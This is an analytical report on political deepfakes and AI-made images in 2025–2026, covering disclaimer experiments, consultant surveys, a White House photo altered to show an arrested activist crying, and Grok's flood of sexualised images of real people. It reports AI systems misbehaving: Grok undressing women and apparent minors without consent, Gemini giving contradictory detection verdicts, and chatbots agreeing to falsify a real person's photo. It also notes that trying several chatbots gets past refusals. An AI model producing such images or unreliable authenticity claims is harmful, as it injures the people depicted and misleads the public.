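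Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a similar test by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC). The researchers made two versions of an advertisement for a fictional candidate for mayor. One was filmed normally. The other used the same script, but AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different people saw each version with or without the sentence "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

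Approval of the message fell sharply as soon as the notice appeared, even when the advertisement contained no AI. Viewers also paid closer attention from that point. The notice reduced trust more when it was in larger type, and many viewers missed it in smaller type. People who were comfortable with technology were less likely to say that the notice reduced their trust.

The association has an interest in this finding, because its members make the advertisements that state laws regulate, and its director of advocacy, Julie Sweet, used the study to criticise those laws. The finding is still plausible, since the New York team also found a penalty. But the AI version only showed the mayoral candidate delivering the candidate's own script, not an opponent saying something they never said, so the study measures distrust of the notice rather than anger at a forgery.

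In both experiments the penalty came from the label, so a campaign could avoid it by omitting the label or making it hard to see. Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate loses five points of approval among viewers who notice a label. The average loss would be three points if 60 per cent of viewers noticed a large label, half a point if 10 per cent noticed a faint one, and zero with no label. Disclosure laws therefore give campaigns an incentive to make labels as faint as possible, unless the laws also set a minimum size. The size California required was one reason its law failed in court.

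AI notices seem to hurt the candidate who uses them, unlike the spoken "I approve this message", which made some attacks more believable.

AI labels may do much less to weaken the argument an advertisement makes. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Telling readers that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive, although 92 per cent of participants believed what they were told about who wrote it, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than younger people did. A label ought to matter more for video, because a video of a senator is supposed to be evidence of something the senator did, while a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it. Even so,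 the New York experiment found that a label did not help the target of an attack.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows voters a real deepfake from 2025 or 2026 and measures how they would vote. Polls from 2026 mostly ask about AI in general. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), an article on the poll-analysis website FiftyPlusOne, cites a May survey by Siena University and The New York Times in which 16 per cent of registered voters called AI mostly good and 35 per cent called it mostly bad. Among Republicans, the figures were 22 and 27 per cent. In a Marist University survey in March, 85 per cent of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

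These figures fit the first study by Jungherr and colleagues, which also found widespread dislike. Neither the figures nor the consultants' poll on fake videos of opponents shows whether that dislike changes votes.

Surveys of consultants help test Harper's claim that the norm is crumbling. The AAPC surveyed 200 of its members in spring 2025 and 213 in March 2026. It asked whether various uses of AI were ethical, including making a realistic recording of a candidate reading a quotation that had only appeared in print. The Schumer video did the same thing, but with pictures as well as sound. The NRSC released that video between the two surveys, and its first deepfake of Talarico during the second.

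| AI recording of a candidate's printed quotation | Ethical, 2025 | Ethical, 2026 | Unethical, 2025 | Unethical, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With disclosure | 42% | 48% | 46% | 40% |
| Without disclosure | 10% | 14% | 84% | 76% |

Opinion moved slightly towards acceptance in both cases, according to AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), but each survey had about 200 respondents, so the changes could be due to chance. Most consultants still condemned the undisclosed version. The share who counted misleading deepfakes among their three greatest concerns about AI hardly changed, from 65 to 63 per cent, while the share who used AI at work at least weekly rose from 59 to 83 per cent. The distinction between disclosed and undisclosed uses was not new, since 90 per cent of members had already rejected undisclosed edits that change the context of a video, according to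 AAPC's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025).

The gap between the parties was small too. Among Republican consultants, 48 per cent accepted the disclosed recording and 19 per cent the undisclosed one, compared with 45 and 13 per cent among Democrats. So differences in the consultants' ethics can't explain why Republicans made most of the AI advertisements in 2026.

If the surveys are right, consultants' views of right and wrong have changed much less than their behaviour. Their estimate of the consequences may have changed instead. One Democrat told the AAPC that without real penalties, the more ruthless side "will have an unfair advantage". Another member, who had judged the association's annual awards, was alarmed that some entries contained fabricated video of opposing candidates. Consultants who submit such work evidently do not expect their colleagues to shun them for it.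 Others see nothing wrong with the practice. A Republican member wrote that "AI dramatizations are ethically no different than actors". The comparison is fair for a staged scene but weak for a realistic copy of an opponent's face.

State disclosure laws might deter even consultants who accept these techniques, but most of those who knew about the laws had not yet changed how they work.

### Who the videos are for

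Campaigns keep making AI-generated attacks even if most voters dislike them and an attack with a visible label reduces support for its sponsor. One possible reason is that the videos are not meant to win over undecided voters. *FiftyPlusOne* suggests that they help a candidate go viral among people online who already like the candidate, which can bring donations, followers and a national profile, though the article adds, "I can only speculate here."

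The article's main example is Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026. Pratt became well known partly through AI-made videos that put him and his opponents in comic-book scenes. Fans made many of the videos, and Pratt shared them on his accounts. The article points out that a national audience can't vote in a city election, so a video can succeed online without helping the candidate win.

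Brennen told *Marketplace* that political advertisements have little effect on which candidate people choose and matter more for turnout and fundraising. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that mass persuasion is difficult by any method and that commentators overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections. If so, campaigns have less to gain from trying to convert their opponents' voters with deepfakes than critics tend to assume, and getting attention may be a more realistic goal.

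Jackson and Harper note that the candidates who tried chatbots and synthetic callers in 2024 all lost but received widespread news coverage. In the 2025 race for lieutenant governor of Virginia, the Republican John Reid, who also lost, debated an AI version of the Democrat Ghazala Hashmi after she declined his invitations to debate. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a study of X posts about the 2024 presidential election, in which AI images from the most widely shared accounts tended to draw more positive and less abusive replies. This would be expected if most of the people replying were fans, but it doesn't prove they were.

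The explanation fits free posts better than paid advertising. The NRSC posted the Schumer video on its own accounts, where many viewers would have been Republicans or reporters. But part of the midterm spending on AI advertisements went on broadcast television, which is an expensive way to reach people who already follow a campaign online. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* that Citizens for Sanity's advertisements about Talarico had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June 2026. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so one person can account for several, and the total does not show how many viewers were undecided.

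At least one of those advertisements seems designed to change what voters believe about Talarico. He had said that the southern border should have a welcome mat and "a lock on the door". The advertisement showed a fake Talarico rolling out the mat for armed, tattooed men, and left out the lock. A conservative donor might enjoy this, but it also gives a less committed viewer a false idea of his position.

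*FiftyPlusOne* suggests that such advertisements may backfire. If a label makes viewers doubt the claim that Talarico holds some extreme view, they may also doubt a more credible advertisement that later makes the same claim. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The consultants' study measured approval of a message during a single advertisement and did not test a later one. In the New York experiment, a labelled attack did not change the target's rating, which gives no sign that viewers had sided with the target.

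The New York results raise a different problem for the idea that the videos are for supporters, because people from the sponsor's own party were among those who rated the sponsor lower. If ordinary supporters react that way, a labelled deepfake hurts the sponsor among the people it is supposed to excite. Both findings could hold if the supporters who share political videos and give money enjoy an attack that the average party voter finds distasteful, as Terman's account of people who take pride in outsiders' criticism would suggest. Another possibility is that supporters never notice the label.

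Donation records could test part of this, but nobody seems to have compared a campaign's donations in the days before and after it posted a deepfake. A jump would support *FiftyPlusOne*'s guess and give a dollar value for the attention, which the decision rule counts as part of G.

Less direct evidence comes from which campaigns use AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that incumbents' campaigns produced significantly less detectable AI content than challengers' campaigns between 2023 and 2025. Challengers usually need attention more than incumbents do and have less of a reputation to protect, so this pattern would appear if campaigns were weighing publicity against disapproval. It would also appear if challengers had less money to pay writers and designers. Because the study counted routine website text as well as images, its results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

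## The White House's altered arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of a woman whom federal agents had arrested that morning. Somebody had altered it to show her crying. Unlike in the campaigns described so far, the publisher was a government office, and the person pictured was a private citizen in the government's custody.

Nekima Levy Armstrong is a civil rights lawyer and a former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP. The previous Sunday she had helped lead a protest during a service at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, where an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official is reportedly a pastor. Protests had spread through the area after an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good on 7 January.

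### Two versions of one picture

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the arrest on X at 9:28 a.m. Eastern time, and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph at 10:21, according to The Republic. In Noem's picture, an agent with a blurred face leads Levy Armstrong away, and she looks calm. About half an hour later, the White House posted an altered version. Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) describes her in that version with her mouth open, her forehead wrinkled and tears running down her face. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". The White House did not disclose the change on the picture or in the post. Vice President JD Vance reposted it.

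Her skin was also darker in the White House version, but this change received less attention than the tears. Nobody has established whether the darkening was intentional.

### How reporters established the change

The two pictures showed that one of them was false, but not which one. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* used image-search tools, which found the earliest copy of the calm version in Noem's posts and the earliest copy of the weeping version on the White House account. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, had watched the arrest and said she was not crying. The next day, her husband's video settled the matter. Brook and Raza (2026) reported in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* that the video runs for more than seven minutes and that she talks with the agents throughout without appearing to cry. An agent who was filming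 her with a phone told her, "It's not going to be on Twitter."

Forensic tools added less. Hola America News' *Experts* reports that The New York Times ran the picture through Resemble.AI, a commercial detector, which found signs of manipulation. Hany Farid, the Berkeley professor who had criticised the Schumer video, told CBS News that AI was probably involved but that he could not tell how the edit was made. If someone used ordinary photo editing, the picture was a cheapfake, but it was just as deceptive.

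The Intercept also tried SynthID, Google's system for embedding invisible marks in the output of its AI tools and detecting them later. Google directs the public to run the check through its chatbot, Gemini. The reporters uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's original. According to Gemini's response, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two. After the reporters published that finding, Google told them that it could not reproduce the result and asked them to try again.

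On the second attempt, Gemini did not mention SynthID and described the White House picture as an authentic photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked stoic. On a third attempt less than an hour later, Gemini invoked SynthID and said that Google's AI had not made the picture, though another company's might have. Google never explained the contradiction, according to The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026). The reporters rewrote their headline. They had not kept the wording of their first question, which made the failure harder to trace.

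Either the first check found a mark that did not exist or the third missed a real one. The second reply may not have involved a check, and it is the most worrying of the three because an official who wanted to deny the alteration could have quoted it. No official did, so the detector's failure made little difference here. It would matter more if no original existed and the publisher insisted that the picture was real.

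### "The memes will continue"

That afternoon Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, reposted the picture with a message to people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes". He wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." When reporters asked whether the photograph was genuine, the press office sent them a link to his post. Daniel Dale of CNN treated that reply as confirmation that the photograph was not genuine, according to Mediaite's *The White House Confirms It Altered Photo of Arrested Protester*. Another press officer, Abigail Jackson, mocked the criticism.

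Calling the altered photograph a meme, a picture people usually share as a joke, changes what the White House can be accused of. Viewers expect an arrest photograph to show how a real person looked at a particular moment, and this one was false. They don't expect that of a joke, so anyone who complains that it is untrue seems to have missed the point. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, that the word seemed meant to class the picture with the administration's earlier cartoons and so shield it from criticism. He thought the altered photograph's purpose was much more ambiguous than theirs. The earlier images included Trump dressed as the pope and Trump roaring beside a lion, which no one was likely to mistake for news.

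Some people who study or make such material take a milder view. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame compared edited images of this kind to newspaper political cartoons, though he found a "notable lack of decorum" in official accounts posting them. A cartoonist could have drawn Levy Armstrong in tears without deceiving anybody. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, told Huamani that people who spend their lives online would immediately recognise the picture as a meme. He said their grandparents might not, but would ask their grandchildren about it because it looked real, and that a fierce reaction would help it spread.

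In his defence of the picture, Henry concedes that some viewers will think it is real, and he treats their confusion as useful publicity. By the test suggested earlier, the picture is only partly satire. Supporters who knew the tears were fake could still enjoy seeing an opponent humiliated. But viewers who did not know would believe she had broken down, and nothing in the picture gave them reason to doubt it, since the rest of it showed a real arrest.

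A White House spokesperson told NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington, that the account posts memes "to effectively communicate our message", and that reporters should cover the crimes of illegal immigrants and of the people who had "stormed a place of worship". In the same email, quoted in NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, the spokesperson insisted that pictures of ICE detainees that Trump had shown to the press "were not digitally altered". The White House therefore still wanted the public to believe some of its photographs. Farid's main objection was that posts like the altered one make this harder, because viewers can no longer tell which official pictures they are supposed to trust.

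### The correction, the press and the court case

Users of X attached a Community Note explaining that the photograph had been altered and that Noem had posted the unedited one. Neither the White House nor X appears to have removed the picture. Press coverage was wide and mostly hostile, and it continued into November 2026, when News From The States' *Federal agents arrested the wrong Black woman* (2026) described the image as doctored. The article reported that agents looking for Levy Armstrong had first tackled and detained another woman, who suffered a concussion.

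Levy Armstrong's lawyers also used the picture in her criminal case. Prosecutors had charged her with conspiring to intimidate people exercising a constitutional right and asked to hold her before trial. Two judges refused, and she left custody on 23 January. About a week later her lawyers asked the court to lift conditions on her release, such as needing permission to travel to other states. Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake* reported that they cited the altered photograph as evidence of the government's bad faith and pointed out that co-defendants released after the photograph was published had faced no such restrictions.

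Defence lawyers who spoke to The Intercept disagreed about how much the picture would matter. Jeffrey Lichtman thought it might prejudice jurors, because some people would read fear as guilt, and said he would use it to argue that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby expected no dismissal and no meaningful sanction from a judge. So far his prediction has held. The case, which had grown to include four journalists and 34 activists as defendants, was still pending in late August 2026. *A Federal Judge Is Examining the Justice Department's Case Against Don Lemon* (Tensley and Paul, 2026) reports that Judge Laura Provinzino had by then ordered prosecutors to hand over records of what they told the grand jury. Her order concerned alleged irregularities before the grand jury, not the photograph.

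Another White House post may be more useful to the defence. On 30 January, eight days after the altered picture, the account celebrated the arrest of Don Lemon, a former CNN presenter who had livestreamed the protest, by posting his photograph with the words "When life gives you lemons…". *Don Lemon’s Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* reproduces the post as evidence that the government is punishing him for his journalism. If the argument succeeds, the post will have helped to get the Justice Department's case dismissed, but the dismissal would not penalise the people who wrote it.

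Dorr's promise was accurate in that the account did not become more restrained. Axios described a stream of AI-generated White House posts in its coverage of the midterm campaigns. But nobody seems to have published a count that separates fantastical images from realistic alterations, so it is unclear whether the White House altered another arrest photograph in 2026.

### Why the sanctions did not work

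Public criticism was unlikely to hurt the White House much. Its account was addressing Trump supporters who spend a lot of time online, and according to Henry, outrage helps the account reach them. The president cannot run for a third term, and his communications staff never face voters. Levy Armstrong's supporters were the people least able to embarrass Trump. Terman's research suggests that criticism from Republican officials or conservative media would have been more likely to work, but little seems to have appeared.

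X was also unlikely to remove the picture. It had already left up the Schumer video and the Harris parody despite its rule on manipulated media. Even if X had removed the picture, the administration could have posted it on Truth Social, where Trump regularly posts AI images.

The law offers even less, since no federal statute covers altered images of people in general. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images, and state election laws protect candidates and election officials, not protesters. Professional rules forbid lawyers in a case to make public statements likely to prejudice a jury. Bower, Columbus and Edwards (2026) argue in *'When Life Gives You Lemons'* that the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division almost certainly broke those rules in this prosecution. The rules would not apply to Dorr and his colleagues, who were not acting as lawyers in the case.

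Kushner called the picture defamation, but no one appears to have sued over it by December 2026. The law professor Eric Goldman explained in Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?* why a suit would be difficult. Levy Armstrong would have to prove a false statement of fact, and the government could argue that the picture was parody or obviously false. Goldman called that argument sophistry but thought it might win, so calling the picture a "meme" could help the White House in court as well as in public. Levy Armstrong would also have to show harm to her reputation, although many people would think no worse of someone for crying during an arrest. Because she is probably a public figure, she would have to prove that the publisher knew the picture was false or did not care, which should be the easiest part since the White House had the original.

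A more basic obstacle is that the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the United States over wrongs by its employees, excludes libel and slander. When somebody sues an employee over something done as part of the job, federal law generally makes the United States the defendant instead, and the exclusion then ends the case. That leaves elections as the remedy, and Goldman doubted that voters still punish politicians for publishing false information.

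### Which AI tools would make the edit

A company whose software makes such pictures could refuse to make them. Gizmodo asked several chatbots to edit a photograph of Levy Armstrong so that she appeared to be crying. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT complied. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused, and Claude replied that adding false emotions to photographs of real people could mislead others. Grok was out of service. This was an informal test of one request, and different wording might have produced other results.

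Refusals also vary with the task. In August 2026, Notebookcheck reported that the German newsroom CORRECTIV had asked four chatbots to turn eight false claims into fake news posts from real broadcasters. Copilot, which had refused to add the tears, made the posts but visibly labeled them as AI-generated. Meta AI refused the false claims. Yet Meta AI and Grok were the least restrictive when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center tested which tools would depict real public figures, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

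A person who wants a fake image needs only one tool to produce it. If each of five tools independently refuses such a request four times in five, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so someone who tries them all would succeed about two times in three. Refusals may still stop a casual user who gives up after the first attempt, but they would hardly hinder a communications office, whose staff could add the tears with ordinary editing software.

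### Did the example spread to campaigns?

Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, told Huamani that officials who share such images give others in power permission to post unlabelled synthetic media. The experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues suggests how a single public event could have that effect.

The arrest photograph cannot have started the campaigns' use of deepfakes, because the NRSC published its deepfake of Schumer three months before it. Trump's earlier AI images might have encouraged that use, as Harper and Linzer believed. The large Republican share of AI advertisements in 2026 fits their view, but it fits equally well with Ridout's explanation that Republican voters minded AI less.

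Campaigns also kept offering justifications that the White House did not, such as the NRSC's "own words" defence of its fake video of Talarico and the satire notice on Paxton's fake video of Cornyn dancing. No campaign is known to have cited the Levy Armstrong picture as a precedent. Two months after the picture appeared, most of the consultants the AAPC surveyed still condemned undisclosed AI recordings of candidates.

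Few people expected campaigns to be truthful about opponents, so campaigns may be the wrong place to look for the photograph's influence. The photograph broke a stricter expectation, that a government will not falsify the record of an arrest it has made. Other federal agencies had already adopted the White House's AI-driven style of messaging, according to Khaleej Times. A better test of Srinivasan's claim would be whether police forces or state governments have since altered pictures of people in their custody, but nobody appears to have studied this.

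## Grok's sexualised images of real people

On 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs with its built-in chatbot, Grok. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and owns X. People had been asking Grok to undress women since at least May 2025, but after the feature launched they did so in enormous numbers. A user would reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture in public, where she and her followers could see it. Some users asked for sexual poses, or for blood and bruises, and some of the people in the photographs were children.

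The request usually appeared above the picture, so probably few viewers were deceived. The harm was to the woman pictured, who had not consented. In the political cases X had only declined to take down other people's deepfakes, but here its own software made the pictures and its network published them. The company could therefore have stopped most of this without judging anyone's speech.

### How many images Grok made

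The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. Its researchers sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count, which was 12,995 sexualised images, or 65 per cent of the sample:

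0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The estimate of 3 million sexualised images is not the number of real people whom Grok undressed. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the researchers counted any picture of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with bodily fluids. The generated picture of himself in a bikini that Musk reposted would presumably have counted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the researchers did not look at the requests, so they could not separate altered photographs from pictures of people whom Grok had invented.

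The New York Times separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The CCDH figure for women alone was almost two million in eleven days, or about 180,000 a day. A third analysis, covering 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, found 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, which is about 160,000 a day and 84 times the output of the five leading deepfake websites combined. The three counts used different definitions, so their closeness is partly luck, but they all indicate a large problem.

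The figure for children is less certain. CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of the images were sexualised pictures of people who were probably children. That is half a per cent of the total, so the estimate must rest on about 100 pictures in the sample. A count of 100 could be off by about 20 either way by chance, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 before allowing for mistakes about age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. This overstates what the sample can show, because the true number could be lower or higher and some of the pictures may not meet the legal definition.

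### What Musk and xAI said

Musk's first response, on 2 January as the coverage spread, was to write that he "couldn't stop laughing" at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. Journalists who asked xAI for comment received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

X's more serious answer was to blame its users. A spokesperson said that the company removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible, and that it would treat people who prompted Grok to make such content as if they had uploaded it. This argument has some merit, because the law usually punishes the person who sets out to do harm and not the maker of the tool. But the user only typed a request, while Grok made the picture and posted it from an account that the company ran. Section 230 protects platforms only for content that someone else supplied, so it may protect X less here than it does for ordinary posts.

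On 14 January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." The counts of images on X are consistent with his statement, since they included swimwear. The evidence from Grok's separate website and app is harder to reconcile with it. Wired reported that users were making much more graphic material there, and AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, judged that almost a tenth of 800 recovered items showed very young-looking, photorealistic people in sexual activity. However, the researchers estimated ages by eye, and Musk had claimed only that he was not aware of such images.

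Musk made the charge of censorship on 10 January, after the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had called the images "disgraceful" and said that all options were on the table, possibly including a ban on X. Musk said the British government "want any excuse for censorship" and called it "fascist". The censorship charge deserves an answer as an objection to banning X, because a ban would silence millions of people who had never asked Grok for anything, and a government that dislikes a network's politics could use a scandal as a pretext. But it is a poor objection to restricting the feature, because undressing a stranger in a photograph expresses no opinion that a government might want to suppress, and X could turn the feature off without deleting any political posts.

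### Each company step and what came before it

| Date (2026) | Pressure on the company | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report Grok to prosecutors; press coverage grows | Musk jokes about the pictures |
| 5–6 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asks X for an explanation; Ireland's regulator consults the European Commission | X says it will punish users who make illegal images |
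| 9 January | Starmer raises a possible ban; Japan's government summons X's local subsidiary | Grok's account on X makes images only for paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | Musk accuses the British government of censorship |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces an investigation | X says Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
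| 15–16 January | Campaigners ask Apple and Google to drop the apps; the Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 21–23 January | The Philippines and Malaysia lift their blocks; 35 state attorneys general write to xAI | xAI promises the Philippines to remove certain tools |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| By 19 March | Three Tennessee teenagers had sued on 16 March | Image-making on Grok's own site and app becomes subscribers-only |

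The decision on 9 January to limit some of Grok's image tools to subscribers followed a week of bad press, but ministers and regulators in several countries were already involved by then, so it cannot clearly be credited to criticism alone. The restriction was also weak, because non-subscribers could still use X's "Edit image" button and Grok's own website and app, and anyone Grok turned away was invited to subscribe. Engadget judged that the change had merely turned the problem into a premium feature, though payment details do make abusers easier to trace, which is a real argument for it.

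The restriction of 14 January was broader, and in the five days before it two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its case. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, interprets the change as a response to mounting pressure from regulators in Britain, California and elsewhere. X's announcement supports that interpretation. Besides changing the Grok account, X said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where that is illegal. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the block to those places.

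The campaigners' letters to Apple and Google, the Philippine block, the attorneys general's letter and the European Commission's case all came after 14 January, so they could not have prompted that day's change unless xAI anticipated them. California's investigation is a doubtful cause because Bonta announced it the same day and a software change takes time to prepare. The most likely public causes are the two earlier Asian blocks, the British case and the press coverage, but these all came within a fortnight and their effects cannot be separated.

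The table would not show private pressure, and an advertiser, a payment company or an app store may have warned xAI privately. Three Democratic senators also wrote to the heads of Apple and Google that month, asking them to remove X and Grok. It is unknown what xAI would have done if no government had acted. The nearest comparison is with 2025, when reporters described Grok undressing women in May and xAI added an easier editing feature in December. But far fewer people were using Grok in this way then, and hardly anybody was complaining.

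The March rule limiting image generation to subscribers is the least informative step for judging whether outside pressure influenced xAI. It came three days after a lawsuit, but xAI also had a commercial reason to charge for images, because they are expensive to generate.

### Blocking as a sanction

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, and its communications minister called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Its block lasted from 10 January to 1 February, Malaysia's from 11 to 23 January, and the Philippines' from 16 to 21 January. Malaysia restored access after X said it had added safety measures.

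Blocking a service penalises the company before the government has proved its case, which it may never do. A regulator that wants to impose a fine must investigate, hear the company's defence, reach a decision and often defend it in court, while the company keeps operating. A block deprives the company of users from the first day until the government is satisfied. In the decision rule, q rises to one immediately and L grows with every day of delay. Blocking also cuts off people who used Grok for harmless purposes such as homework, and a government could use the same power just as easily to suppress criticism.

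A government also has to be able to tell whether the company has kept its word. All three governments lifted their blocks based on promises or newly announced measures. None appears to have reimposed its block when later reports suggested that Grok was still producing such images.

Britain can also block a service, but ministers cannot order it themselves. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must apply to a court, which in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance may order internet providers to block a site, or advertisers and payment companies to stop working with it. Britain considered blocking X, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, called for sanctions against the country if it did. Indonesia and Malaysia do not seem to have faced a comparable threat.

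### Did the restrictions hold?

The restrictions of 14 January worked only in part. Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept its case open. They applied to the Grok account that replies to people on X. CBS News reported on 26 January that verified X users, and anyone using the separate Grok app or website, could still use Grok to undress people in images.

Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised pictures of people even when the user said that the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, October 2026). This is worse for the company than the January flood, because a chatbot that receives only a request for a bikini picture might be unable to tell whether the person agreed, whereas here the user had said that the subject had not.

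In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit material still on Grok's platform. Some of those pictures could have been generated before the restrictions, so continued hosting is not proof of continued generation. Nobody seems to have repeated the CCDH count for a later period, so the size of any fall is unknown. Repeating the January method would overstate the improvement, because images in public replies on X were the easiest to count and the ones the company restricted most tightly.

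### Eleven months of investigations

By early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined X or xAI over these images, and no settlement with a victim is publicly known.

One reason is that Ofcom could pursue X for pictures that appeared on X, but not xAI for what people made privately with Grok's app, where Wired had found the worst material. The Online Safety Act regulates services on which users share content with one another, and in February Ofcom decided that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Ofcom (2026) explained in the same announcement how far the Act covers chatbots. Ofcom's researchers ran their own tests of Grok on X in February and March.

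Ofcom had not issued the provisional notice that must come before a finding against X by 14 October, when its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) last reported progress. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. During the investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts that had not proved their age could see pornography on X, a fault unrelated to Grok. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom reported it, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside. In May, X also agreed to review reports of hate and terrorist content faster, and it then met its targets. These two changes fit Snyder's advice, that criticism works best when it names a specific act the target can change, better than anything that happened in public in January.

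The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission will examine whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the service, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle, a legal scholar who studied X's three annual risk reports, found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The duty to report means little if a platform can leave a product out of its own risk report, and Vergnolle wants the Commission to settle whether it can, whatever else it decides.

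The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. Its only fine against X under the Act, €120 million in December 2025, was for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks, and followed a two-year investigation. At that pace, it would decide the Grok case in early 2028. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). xAI can therefore give less weight to a European penalty, because it may come late, xAI might win in court, and US pressure might lead the Commission to back down.

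Elsewhere the cases are at various stages:

- Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law, the clearest official finding against it so far.
- In Paris, prosecutors searched X's offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, which he did not attend. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that they suspect he encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. If they are right, R was negative for Musk, but that remains a suspicion.
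- Irish police had 244 investigations open by March, about half of them involving child abuse material. Britain's and Ireland's data protection authorities have also opened cases.
- In the United States, the Tennessee teenagers, the city of Baltimore and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, have sued xAI.

A British lawsuit may be the one most likely to change Grok. Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, sued in June over sexualised images of herself, claiming misuse of private information. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that in July Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok. An order to alter the software would affect a company of xAI's size more than damages for one person, which would be trivial, and breaking the order would risk contempt of court.

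### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, before the scandal. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic one made with AI, or to threaten to do so. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the image shows an adult and three when it shows a minor.

The other part has applied to platforms since 19 May 2026. A service that hosts users' content must give people a way to report intimate images of themselves, remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties from services that fail to comply, but victims cannot sue under the Act.

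X would now have to remove a qualifying picture that Grok had posted, but only after somebody asks. At the rate measured on 5 and 6 January, Grok would make more than 320,000 further images in the 48 hours allowed for removing one. Each woman would have to find the pictures of herself and file her own requests. This remedy is useful when a former partner uploads a single photograph, but it was not designed for a service that makes the images itself.

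The Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not apply to many of the January pictures, such as those edited to show a stranger in a bikini. Canadian legislators faced the same problem when they amended a criminal bill to include "nearly nude" images but voted down a proposal to cover sexualised or humiliating ones, such as pictures with added bruises. A wider definition would cover more abuse but also more jokes, such as Musk's picture of Bill Gates in a bikini.

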